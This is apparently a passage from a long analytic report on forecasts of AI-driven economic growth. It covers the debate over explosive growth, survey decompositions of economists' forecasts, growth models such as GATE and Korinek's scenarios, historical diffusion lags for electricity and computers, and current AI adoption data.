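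**Time and infrastructure.** Besides his doubts about the historical record, Benjamin Jones objects that an economy that doubles every two and a half years would have to replace much of its equipment almost as soon as it was built. Moving from horses to aircraft required airports, suppliers and new skills. Automating the driver does not make a car journey faster, and adding more self-driving cars may only cause more traffic. A large gain in transport would require inventing and building a new way to travel. Invention also involves delays that intelligence cannot easily shorten, such as waiting for a bigger particle collider to be built so that an AI system's theory can be tested.

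Davidson replied that AI could raise output a great deal before anyone needs new infrastructure. It could give everyone expert medical, legal and business advice, and guide plumbers and factory workers through difficult jobs. Jones answered that such services would quickly become cheap and make up little of GDP, which returned them to the dispute over weak links. He agreed that 30% growth is more plausible for a limited period, such as a decade, than for a century, after which people would be about 250 billion times richer. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because even a decade of 30% growth would make the economy 14 times as large.

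*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argues that models like Erdil and Besiroglu's assume their conclusion, because they let the economy add workers without limit. It compares AI workers with migrant workers in Qatar, whose supply is nearly unlimited, so each additional worker adds very little value. The comparison is only partly fair, because Qatar can bring in workers faster than it can put them to good use, whereas in these models the economy also builds machines for the AI workers.

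The essay also cites Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity halves every 13 years, and says this should weaken forecasts of self-reinforcing research, but Erdil and Besiroglu's value of 0.32 already includes that decline. The essay makes a stronger point in doubting that the value will stay at 0.32. Bloom and colleagues measured it while research effort grew by about 5% a year, and nobody knows whether it would hold if effort grew tenfold in a few years. If the returns to research fell towards zero, any drop in capital's exponent below 1 would make Erdil and Besiroglu's condition fail.

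**New products.** The Foundation for American Innovation essay observes that a pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but its customers eventually want hamburgers, and a better way to make pizza does not help much with those. Some economists have built this into models where new firms and products spread research so thinly that growth stays steady. Davidson examines the best developed of these models, by the economist Pietro Peretto, and finds two implausible consequences. The number of firms has to grow faster than the population, and a ban on new firms would send output to infinity. He still takes the model as a small reason to expect steady growth, because it shows that market forces might limit growth. The essay predicts that AI will speed growth up, perhaps dramatically, before it settles down, but does not expect it to stay at 30%.

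Natural resources may limit how fast an automated economy can grow. They earn less than 5% of world income, according to Trammell and Korinek. If that share stayed at 5% while machines replaced all labour, technology growth of 1% a year would support output growth of 20% a year, compared with 1.5% today. But if machines became plentiful and land did not, landowners could take a growing share of income, and growth would slow.

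Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that only about 1.5% of the world's habitable land is built up. If the economy grew 30% a year and people used land no more efficiently than they do now, buildings would cover all of it within about 16 years. If most land were kept for farms and forests and only a tenth could be built on, that tenth would be full in about seven years. Physical limits therefore don't rule out a burst of explosive growth, but they could make it short.

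**Politics and regulation.** Benjamin Jones expects pilots, doctors, lawyers and unionized government workers to resist machines that make their skills worthless. He adds that most people live in countries that have failed to adopt existing technology, often because of bad government. Erdil and Besiroglu think resistance would delay explosive growth but probably not prevent it. They point out that England banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted machinery exports from the 1780s to the 1840s, yet other countries obtained both the workers and the machines.

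The English example is weak evidence, because England was trying to keep technology in. A medical board that wants to keep AI doctors out has a much easier task, since it controls who may practise. Davidson's better argument is that explosive growth needs only one willing region. A region that began with 5% of world output and grew by 30% a year, while the rest of the world grew by 3%, would produce half of world output in less than 13 years. Long before that, other governments would be under pressure to follow. But the region would need energy, chips and raw materials from elsewhere, and its neighbours could refuse to sell them.

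If machines took 80 years to replace all human work, even a 10,000-fold rise in output would mean that growth averaged only about 12% a year. But Erdil and Besiroglu think full automation is unlikely to take more than 30 to 40 years. They also point out that growth would be slow for most of the period and very fast at the end, because the last tasks to be automated matter most. Some of Jones and Tonetti's simulations show the same pattern.

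### Whether the research feedback has begun

Economic statistics show no explosive growth so far. Korinek and Trammell checked data up to 2025 for the early signs that theory predicts, such as a rapid rise in the share of investment going to computers and robots, and found little. They caution that if the explosion starts in research, economic data may give almost no warning. AI companies' research is a better place to look for early signs.

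OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that AI agents were doing more of its research without help. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

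If a 46% success rate meant that AI instantly did 46% of researchers' work, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 85% faster, not 46%. The actual effect could be smaller, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and still have to check the results. It could be larger if cheap agents let researchers try many ideas they would otherwise have skipped.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's index of AI capabilities had been rising at a steady rate. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, The News International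 reported.

Both statements can be true. In the idea equation, steady progress takes more and more research effort, so AI could be supplying much of the extra effort without any visible acceleration. This feedback would sustain progress, but progress would become explosive only if AI's contribution grew faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

Evidence from other sciences supports Benjamin Jones's point about experiments. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing.

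Mathematics has no such bottleneck, because a computer can check a finished proof. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the period from 1992 to 2025. AI can clearly make research in a whole field many times faster, but it is less clear how far this carries over to AI development. AI researchers can test many ideas on a computer, which makes their work more like mathematics than biology, but large experiments need expensive chips and can take weeks.

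The results in mathematics changed the mind of Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews many AI researchers. Earlier in 2026, he had expected superintelligence to be at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

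Erdil, who helped write the case for explosive growth, expects it to take longer. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040, too late to affect forecasts of average growth from 2025 to 2035.

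## Whether the disagreement is about AI or about economics

Erdil accepts the economic case for explosive growth, but he thinks full automation will probably come too late to affect growth before 2035. Cunningham believes that differing expectations about AI's progress explain most of the gap between economists and AI insiders. "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," he wrote. Karger and colleagues quote this passage and then dispute it. Cunningham thinks the two groups disagree much less about how much AI has affected the economy so far, how fast businesses will adopt it and how easily its services can replace human ones.

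### Human-level AI and half a point of growth

Cunningham argues that low growth forecasts are hard to reconcile with human-level AI arriving soon. If machines could do nearly everything people do, half a percentage point of extra growth a year would be surprisingly small. An economist who forecasts half a point has therefore probably assumed that AI will stay well short of that level. Acemoglu is one such economist, and he doubts that AGI is near.

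A few people think AGI is here or coming but don't expect it to raise economic growth much. Tyler Cowen said in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model was already AGI, but he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. Andrej Karpathy said later that year that AGI was about a decade away, and he expects growth to stay near 2% even with it.

Slow adoption alone does not easily reconcile these views. Suppose AGI takes 20 years to spread through the economy. If it adds half a percentage point to annual growth over that time, the economy will end up only 10.5% larger than it would otherwise have been. Doubling output over the same period would require about 3.5 extra points a year.

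The weak-links formula allows a stricter test. With the low elasticity that Jones and Tonetti prefer, and with no displaced workers moving to other tasks, free cognitive work raises output by 19%. That gain adds 0.9 points a year if spread over 20 years, and half a point a year if spread over about 35. Cowen could therefore be right on both counts, but only if bottlenecks are severe and adoption is very slow. Both conditions are about economics, so people who agree about AGI can still disagree about important economic questions.

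### Splitting up the variation in growth forecasts

Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their survey data. They measured how much economists' growth forecasts vary, then worked out how much of the variation comes from disagreement about AI and how much from disagreement about its effects.

Their method amounts to drawing growth rates at random from the survey. Each draw picks a forecaster, then a scenario according to that forecaster's probabilities, then a growth rate from the range the forecaster considers possible in that scenario. The growth rates drawn this way vary partly because forecasters disagree and partly because each one is unsure.

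An example with two forecasters, A and B, shows how the calculation works.

| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of rapid AI progress | 40% | 10% |
| Expected growth if progress is rapid | 8% | 6% |
| Expected growth otherwise | 2% | 2.4% |
| Overall expected growth | 4.4% | 2.8% |

Forecasters A and B disagree mainly about AI. If B adopted A's probabilities and kept the same growth forecast for each scenario, B's overall forecast would rise from 2.8% to 3.8%. If B instead adopted A's growth forecasts and kept the original probabilities, the overall forecast would fall slightly, to 2.6%.

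The next table shows the share of total variance, a standard measure of spread, that comes from each source in this example and in the survey.

| Source of variation | A and B | Economists, 2030 | Economists, 2050 | AI experts, 2030 | AI experts, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 75.3% | 79.7% | 65.1% |
| Forecasters' own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 3.3% |
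| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 19.4% | 14.3% | 31.1% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

Most of the variation in economists' forecasts comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about AI's economic effects accounts for about 98% of the remaining variation for 2030. Superforecasters and the public show the same pattern. Economists who gave the rapid scenario an above-median probability predicted only slightly faster growth overall than the others did.

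Economists disagree about AI despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But the published shares imply that economists on average expect growth to be only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario. If two economists accepted that figure but put the chance of rapid progress at 6.7% and 20%, their overall forecasts would differ by just 0.13 points. If they both thought rapid progress would add 13 points, their forecasts would differ by 1.7 points.

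Disagreement about AI matters much more to people who expect very capable AI to transform growth. Most AI insiders expect this, so the timing of such AI could be the main source of their disagreements with each other but have little effect on disagreements among economists.

### Whether the survey contradicts Cunningham

The main decomposition by Karger and colleagues covers only economists, but they also ran it on economists and AI experts together. In the combined group, disagreement about effects made up 26.3% of the variance for growth in 2050, and disagreement about the scenarios 0.3%. This comes closer to Cunningham's comparison of economists with insiders, though few of the AI experts hold views as bold as those of the insiders on his list.

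Swapping the two groups' answers gives a more direct test. Weighting the economists' median growth forecasts for 2050 by their median scenario probabilities gives 2.55%. Using the AI experts' probabilities instead raises this only to 2.66%, while using the AI experts' growth forecasts with the economists' probabilities raises it to 3.57%. The test is rough because combining medians this way isn't exact, but the difference is large. On these numbers, the groups differ far more in their beliefs about AI's effects than in their beliefs about how fast AI will progress by 2030.

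In the February 2026 wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, computer scientists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 15%, lower than the economists' 20%. Yet their median forecast for growth to 2030 in that scenario was 5.0%, compared with 3.0% for economists. Cunningham's explanation cannot account for this combination of a lower probability and a higher growth forecast.

The survey may nevertheless count some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines robotics with abilities such as research and coding, so two people can accept the same scenario but imagine AI with different abilities. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that both problems could weaken the contrast with Cunningham. They expect the effect to be small, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same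 way, assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios, because respondents gave full ranges only for their overall forecast and for the rapid scenario. The 0.3% therefore leaves out much of economists' wide disagreement about the chance of slow progress. This omission probably matters only a little. The median growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by 0.6 points, so raising the chance of slow progress from 17% to 60%, at the expense of moderate progress, would lower an overall forecast by about a quarter of a point. By comparison, the middle half of economists' overall forecasts for 2030 spans a full point.

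A more serious problem with the 2050 forecasts is that the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030 and leave the next 20 years open. An AI expert who forecasts 4.0% growth in 2050 after moderate progress may expect much better AI to arrive in the 2030s, while an economist who forecasts 2.8% in the same scenario may expect progress to slow. The decomposition would treat their difference as a dispute about economics, even if they agreed about what any given AI system would do to growth. The 2030 results avoid this problem, but the two groups' median overall forecasts for that date are the same, so there is no gap to explain.

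### GATE's route to 30% growth

Economic models offer another way to test Cunningham's claim. If changing only a model's assumptions about AI can turn a typical economist's forecast into a typical insider's, the two sides could in principle agree about the economics.

GATE is a demanding test because it gives the highest figure on Cunningham's list. Its technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a three-part loop. Investment pays for computing power and research that makes chips and software more efficient. More computing power lets AI take over harder tasks and do more of the tasks it has already learned. Automation then raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more computing power.

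Users can change how much computing power full automation requires and how far below that amount automation starts to take off. They can also change economic settings, such as how easily one task can stand in for another and how much it costs to expand computing capacity quickly.

GATE includes bottlenecks. Its default substitution parameter is −0.65, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1/(1 + 0.65), or about 0.6. That is higher than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti prefer but well below 1. Even so, growth in the model reaches 30% when AI can do about 50 to 70% of tasks.

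Much of this growth depends on investment. The model has a single planner who makes every investment decision for society and, in the default version, knows how AI will develop. Epoch AI's researchers report that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. That is more than 50 times the combined capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that year. The planner invests so much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would capture much of that value.

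The default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which the researchers themselves consider extremely unlikely. To make the model less aggressive, they added three optional restraints:

- AI developers receive only part of the benefit from their research, so they invest less.
- Investors think there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks.
- Workers who lose their tasks to AI never move to other ones.

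With all three in place, growth is 12% when AI can do 40% of tasks, while in the default version it is already above 20% when AI can do only 30%. These economic assumptions therefore greatly reduce growth without changing what AI can do, although growth still becomes explosive around full automation.

GATE also leaves out forces that could make growth slower or faster. It treats physical and mental tasks alike, although robots have progressed more slowly than software, and it leaves out shortages of training data and rules against automating particular jobs. But AI in the model doesn't speed up research outside computing, which *GATE* gives as a reason the estimate may be too low. The planner replaces competing companies, so the model has no market prices, wages or interest rates to compare with real ones.

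### How automation raises growth from 2% to 18%

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) uses a simpler model that seems to support Cunningham more clearly. Every scenario has the same economic parameters, including an elasticity of 0.5. Tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and machines take over harder tasks as computing improves.

In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek describes the distribution of task complexity as the key difference between his scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, some tasks are always too hard for machines. The share of tasks left to people shrinks by about 1% a year, and output grows by about 2% a year. In the baseline AGI scenario, human work has a maximum difficulty, which machines reach within 20 years. Growth then settles at 18%.

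The 18% itself comes from economic assumptions. Once machines can do everything, the long-run growth rate in the model is

growth = (A − δ − ρ)/η = (0.5 − 0.10 − 0.04)/2 = 0.18

A is yearly output per unit of capital, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and η measures how strongly they want to keep consumption steady over time. The speed of automation does not appear in the formula. It affects when the economy approaches 18% growth, but not the rate it eventually reaches.

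To grow that fast, the economy has to save 56% of its output, compared with about 24% at the start of the simulation. People in the model save more because capital earns a much higher return after full automation. If they kept saving 25%, growth would be 25% × 0.5 − 10%, or 2.5%. If they saved 40%, it would be 10%. Two people could therefore agree that AI will do all human work within 20 years and still forecast very different growth because they disagree about saving.

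Korinek and Suh show that natural resources could matter just as much in the long run. Their baseline has no land or minerals in fixed supply. When they add a fixed resource that earns a share of income, the economy eventually stops growing even with full automation, unless technology improves in other ways. When they also let AI automate research, output can take off faster than in the baseline.

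### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues published an interactive version of their Anthropic model that lets users enter their own assumptions. All three of their scenarios use an elasticity of 0.5 and assume that investment responds to higher returns in the same way. In the model, the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
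| Productivity gain on tasks done with AI, 2030 | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers rather than helping them | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average yearly growth from 2024 to 2030 | 2.3% | 3.4% | 6.9% |

The figures in the last row, calculated from the model's GDP levels, are much lower than those in the row above because most of the acceleration comes after 2027. The five-year averages in the survey by Karger and colleagues are closer to those in the last row than to growth in the final year.

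Three inputs account for most of the spread. They are the share of tasks AI can affect, how often businesses use it for those tasks, and the gain from each use, which the model measures in logarithms. Multiplying the three gives

modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.012

extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.24

The extreme product is 20 times the modest one, and so is the rise in GDP by 2030, at 32.4% against 1.6%.

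The pace of automation in this model depends on both AI's capabilities, which AI researchers study, and how often businesses use AI, which economists study. The share of tasks AI can do and the gain from each use mostly reflect its capabilities, and together they raise the product of the inputs by a factor of 6.7. How often businesses use AI is largely an economic matter, and it raises the product by a factor of three.

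The economic gain from the same AI also depends on assumptions about investment. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises 21% by 2030 if investors respond weakly to higher returns, and 43% if they will supply any amount of capital at the existing return.

Korinek and colleagues leave out several possible sources of faster growth. In their model, AI affects only cognitive work, and robotics does not advance rapidly. AI speeds up research a little, because a richer economy spends more on research, but research does not lead to better AI. Even in the extreme scenario, new ideas add well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, a figure they say is probably too low. They also leave out financial crises and lower spending by unemployed workers, either of which could reduce growth.

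They also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026, asking what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it at work and how much time it would save. They then fed the model the answers from the 3,259 people who completed all the relevant questions. The median result was 5.3% growth in the year to 2030, and the middle half of results ranged from about 3% to 10%. The median rise in GDP implies average growth of about 3.4% a year from 2024.

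When Karger and colleagues asked the public directly for a growth forecast, the median answer for 2030 was 2.4%. The surveys had different samples and took place months apart, but the comparison suggests that people can expect a lot from AI without raising their growth forecasts to match.

### How much of the gap different inputs can reproduce

In the Anthropic model, changing the AI scenario raises the extra growth in 2030 from 0.4 points to 13.4. In Korinek and Suh's model, growth is 16 points higher in the baseline AGI scenario than in business as usual. Different inputs can therefore reproduce nearly half of the headline range of 0.1 to 30 points, including Amodei's 10 to 15%. Reaching 30% by 2035 requires something these scenarios lack, such as GATE's enormous early investment.

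The models show that economists and insiders could share a set of equations and still reach very different forecasts, but not that the two groups agree on the economics. When economists in the survey assume rapid AI progress instead of slow progress, their median growth forecast for 2030 rises by only 1.3 percentage points, from 2.0% to 3.3%. In the Anthropic model, moving from the modest to the extreme scenario raises average growth by 4.6 points, even though the model leaves out the capable robots included in the economists' rapid scenario.

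Part of the difference could come from assumptions about how much businesses will use AI. The survey's scenarios fix what AI can do and let respondents estimate how widely people will use it, while the Anthropic scenarios increase both together. If businesses used AI for only 20% of the tasks it can affect, as in the modest scenario, but every other input stayed at its extreme-scenario value, GDP in the model would rise by roughly 10% by 2030 instead of 32%. Average growth would be about 3.6%, close to the economists' 3.3%.

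Slow adoption is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24% of working hours in 2030. In the calculation with low use, AI does only 10% of the work. Economists who expect wider use but slightly slower growth than in that calculation must also expect a smaller gain from each use of AI.

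## How long new technology takes to spread

Businesses can take decades to adopt a new technology widely and use it productively. In Karger and colleagues' survey, this diffusion lag was the economists' most common reason for forecasting modest growth. The lag exists because a firm usually has to make other changes before it benefits from the technology, such as reorganizing work, retraining staff, connecting the new system to its old ones and satisfying regulators. Economists' favourite example is the electric motor, which American factories first used in about 1883 but which did little for productivity until the 1920s.

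### Electric motors in factories

A typical 19th-century factory had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned iron shafts along each ceiling. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if the work called for a different order. The shafts turned all day even if workers needed only a few machines, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

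The first factories to buy electric motors replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). In one Connecticut mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. During the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft, and a few gave every machine its own motor. Separate motors required five to seven times as much motor capacity, because each had to handle its machine's heaviest load. Most engineers at first advised against them for all but the largest machines. Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power capacity for driving machinery in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

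Replacing the steam engine saved little money. Giving each group of machines a motor typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so this saved less than 1% of those costs. Factories gained much more from reorganizing. With a motor on every machine, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes where the shafts had been, and move one machine without stopping the others. An engineer who summarized manufacturers' reports in 1901 found that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Typical gains may have been smaller, since the figure comes from manufacturers who chose to report their results.

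Electricity took decades to produce a surge in manufacturing productivity. David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, report that total factor productivity in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. They attribute much of the delay to factory owners having little reason to scrap steam-powered plants that still worked. Electricity from regional utilities also didn't become much cheaper until after about 1914.

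David and Wright attribute the surge to changes in the labor market as well as to electricity. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in about a decade. Employers became choosier about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often. Even with these changes, TFP in the private economy as a whole grew by only about 22% over the decade, or 2% a year. Electrification therefore suggests that AI's gains could arrive late, but it is not a precedent for explosive growth once they do.

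### The computer productivity puzzle

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." US labour productivity outside farming had grown by about 3.1% a year from 1950 to 1972. It grew by 1.3% a year from 1972 to 1988 and by only 0.8% from 1988 to 1996, while desktop computers spread across the country.

David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, considers three explanations for why the productivity gains expected from computers had not appeared in the data: the statistics might have missed them, enthusiasts might have oversold computers, or the gains might have needed more time. David favours the third. A technology with so many uses requires new equipment, skills, laws and forms of organization, which typically take "decades, rather than years" to develop.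 Meanwhile, firms waste money on experiments that fail. David thinks enthusiasts suffer from "technological presbyopia", or long-sightedness, seeing a bright future more clearly than the obstacles on the way to it.

Productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s, as David hoped, but the boom faded within about a decade. The earlier weakness also has a simpler explanation. David cites the economist Daniel Sichel, who calculated that computers and software made up so little of the economy's capital that they could add only about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth between 1987 and 1993.

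If computers mainly needed time to affect the economy, AI may too. If computers were mainly too small a part of the economy to have a large effect, AI could have a larger one sooner, because it may take over work that accounts for much more of firms' costs.

### Measured lags across many technologies

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Later estimates for 25 technologies put the average lag at 44 years, but the average for each technology invented since 1950 was between 7 and 18 years.

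In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026) extended this work to 31 technologies, using a method that Diego Comin developed with Martí Mestieri. Their overall average is 41 years. The table shows some of their results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
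| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The lag is the time between a technology's invention and its first real use in a country, averaged over rich and poor countries. It does not include the time the technology then takes to spread within a country or to raise productivity. American factories began using electric motors almost as soon as Thomas Edison started selling power, so most of electricity's 49-year lag is the time it took to reach other countries. The lag for generative AI is close to zero by this measure, because people in much of the world could use ChatGPT within months of its release. We can therefore infer little about US growth up to 2035 from an average lag of 41 or 44 years.

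On average, the adoption lag for a technology invented a century after another is about two-thirds shorter. Solar power and electric cars are exceptions, having spread slowly despite being fairly recent. Both needed expensive equipment that took decades to become competitive. AI software may spread as fast as recent digital technologies, while robots may take much longer.

### Why AI might spread faster

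People who expect rapid growth point out that AI arrives as software on phones and computers that businesses already own. An office can start using a chatbot without waiting for its building to wear out, so the biggest cause of delay in David and Wright's account mostly does not apply. It still applies to physical work, where firms would have to buy robots and perhaps rebuild their premises.

A system that could do a whole job might also require less reorganization, because a manager could give it much the same instructions as a new employee. Factories that swapped a steam engine for an electric motor without reorganizing gained almost nothing, because the swap saved only on fuel, which was at most 3% of their costs. Wages are a much larger cost, so a firm could save a great deal by replacing workers even if it changed nothing else. The argument depends on AI doing the whole job, because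 if it does only half, someone has to redesign the job around it, which brings back the usual delays.

AI might also make itself easier for businesses to adopt. AI Frontiers notes that AI could automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approvals, which electricity and steam could not do. AI could also write the code that connects it to a firm's older systems.

AI might speed up only part of its own adoption in hospitals. A hospital that wants AI to read scans needs an approved device, a way to bill insurers and the agreement of professional boards. It also needs to know who is liable if the system misses a tumour. AI can draft an application in minutes, but it cannot accept legal responsibility or make a board meet sooner. If adoption takes six years, half spent on technical work and paperwork and half on waiting for other people's decisions, it would still take three years even if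 AI made the first half instant.

AI Frontiers suggests watching whether AI spreads quickly in regulated fields such as health care. Census Bureau figures compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* show that it has. The share of health care and social assistance businesses that use AI rose from 18.1% in November 2025 to 27.6% by early October 2026, while the share of all US businesses rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. Regulation does not appear to have held health care back, but the figures count a clinic that uses AI to draft letters the same as one that uses it to diagnose patients, and regulators care far more about diagnosis.

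### How many businesses use AI

In a Census Bureau survey conducted every two weeks, 3.7% of businesses said in September 2023 that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10% said so by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which raised the measured share to about 18%. Because larger firms use AI more, the firms using it employed a larger share of workers, 32% that winter, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used AI, as did 23.3% of those with fewer than five, Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

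In the survey behind these figures, only about 10% of businesses responded during the period when the bureau asked its extra questions about AI, according to the National Academies. Since October 19, 2026, the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI because of an executive order, and the new wording may affect later results.

Firms' short-term plans have so far been a good guide to how many will adopt AI. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption by the end of June was in line with those plans.

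A standard model of diffusion allows a rough comparison with electric motors. Adoption usually starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, following an S-shaped curve. If everyone eventually adopts the technology, the share of users at time t is

share = 1/(1 + e^−(a + bt))

where a sets the starting point and b the speed. For electric motors between 1909 and 1929, b was about 0.12 a year. For US businesses using AI between November 2025 and October 2026, it was about 0.5. At that speed, the share of businesses using AI would rise from a quarter to 78% in about five years, whereas the share of factory power from electric motors took 20.

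The comparison favours AI, because the AI figures count any business that uses it at all, while the motor figures measure the share of power that motors supplied. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. AI has reached businesses several times faster than electric motors did, but most have yet to make it a large part of their work.

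### Productivity and jobs so far

Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. That is just under half a percentage point a year, within the range of most economists' forecasts.

Small businesses sound more positive. Princeton Info's *Census Bureau* reports that nearly half of the small employers in a Federal Reserve survey used AI, and that 71% of those users, or about a third of all the small employers surveyed, reported higher productivity. Some of the difference may come from how people define a gain. An owner who writes emails faster may report higher productivity, while an executive may look for a change in the whole firm's results. National statistics do not settle the matter, since the Federal Reserve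 staff review attributes the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly to causes that predate AI.

Few firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ. In the Census survey that ran from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% said AI had increased their workforce in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and the rest reported no change. Tabarrok notes that the answers were similar two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI.

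The evidence on young workers is less reassuring. Karger and colleagues describe research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that after generative AI became widespread, employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed work. Wages in those occupations rose, which suggests that firms were keeping experienced staff and hiring fewer beginners.

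Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was unrelated to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing young workers directly, the decline should have been larger at firms that used it. This suggests another cause, such as weaker demand, although some firms may have cut hiring because they expected to use AI later. Other research that Karger and colleagues cite finds that the mix of occupations has stayed broadly stable. AI may already be making it harder to start a career in some fields, but the evidence does not show that it has reduced total employment.

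### Building data centres and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it makes any business more productive, because spending on data centres counts as investment. Suppose American companies increase their yearly spending on data centres by $150 billion, about 0.5% of GDP. If $90 billion of the increase pays for imported chips and equipment, the other $60 billion adds about 0.2 percentage points to that year's growth, even if nobody has used the data centres yet.

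To add another 0.2 points the next year, companies would have to raise spending by a similar amount again. If they kept spending at the new level, construction would add nothing to growth that year, and if they cut back, it would reduce growth. GDP growth during a construction boom or slump is therefore poor evidence of whether businesses are using AI well.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is a better guide to AI's effect on the economy than GDP or labour productivity, because data centres add to the capital stock as well as to output. A construction boom can raise GDP and labour productivity while leaving TFP almost unchanged. But TFP can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

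### What GDP misses

GDP can miss some of the benefits of AI. Suppose a family would have paid a lawyer $300 to check a lease but gets equally good advice from a free chatbot. The $300 disappears from GDP. GDP may recover, since the family can spend the money on something else and the lawyer can take another client. But the family now has both the advice and the other purchase, and GDP includes only the purchase. Statisticians could record the gain by treating the chatbot's advice as the same service at a price of zero, but they usually treat a free app and a lawyer as different products.

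Productivity statistics can also mislead about when gains occur. When firms train staff and redesign work around AI, they are making an investment, but the statistics mostly treat the time and money as an ordinary cost. Productivity therefore looks worse than it is while firms are making the changes, and better than it is when the results arrive. David expected similar measurement problems with computers, because new products and ways of working are hard to capture with statistics designed for an older economy.

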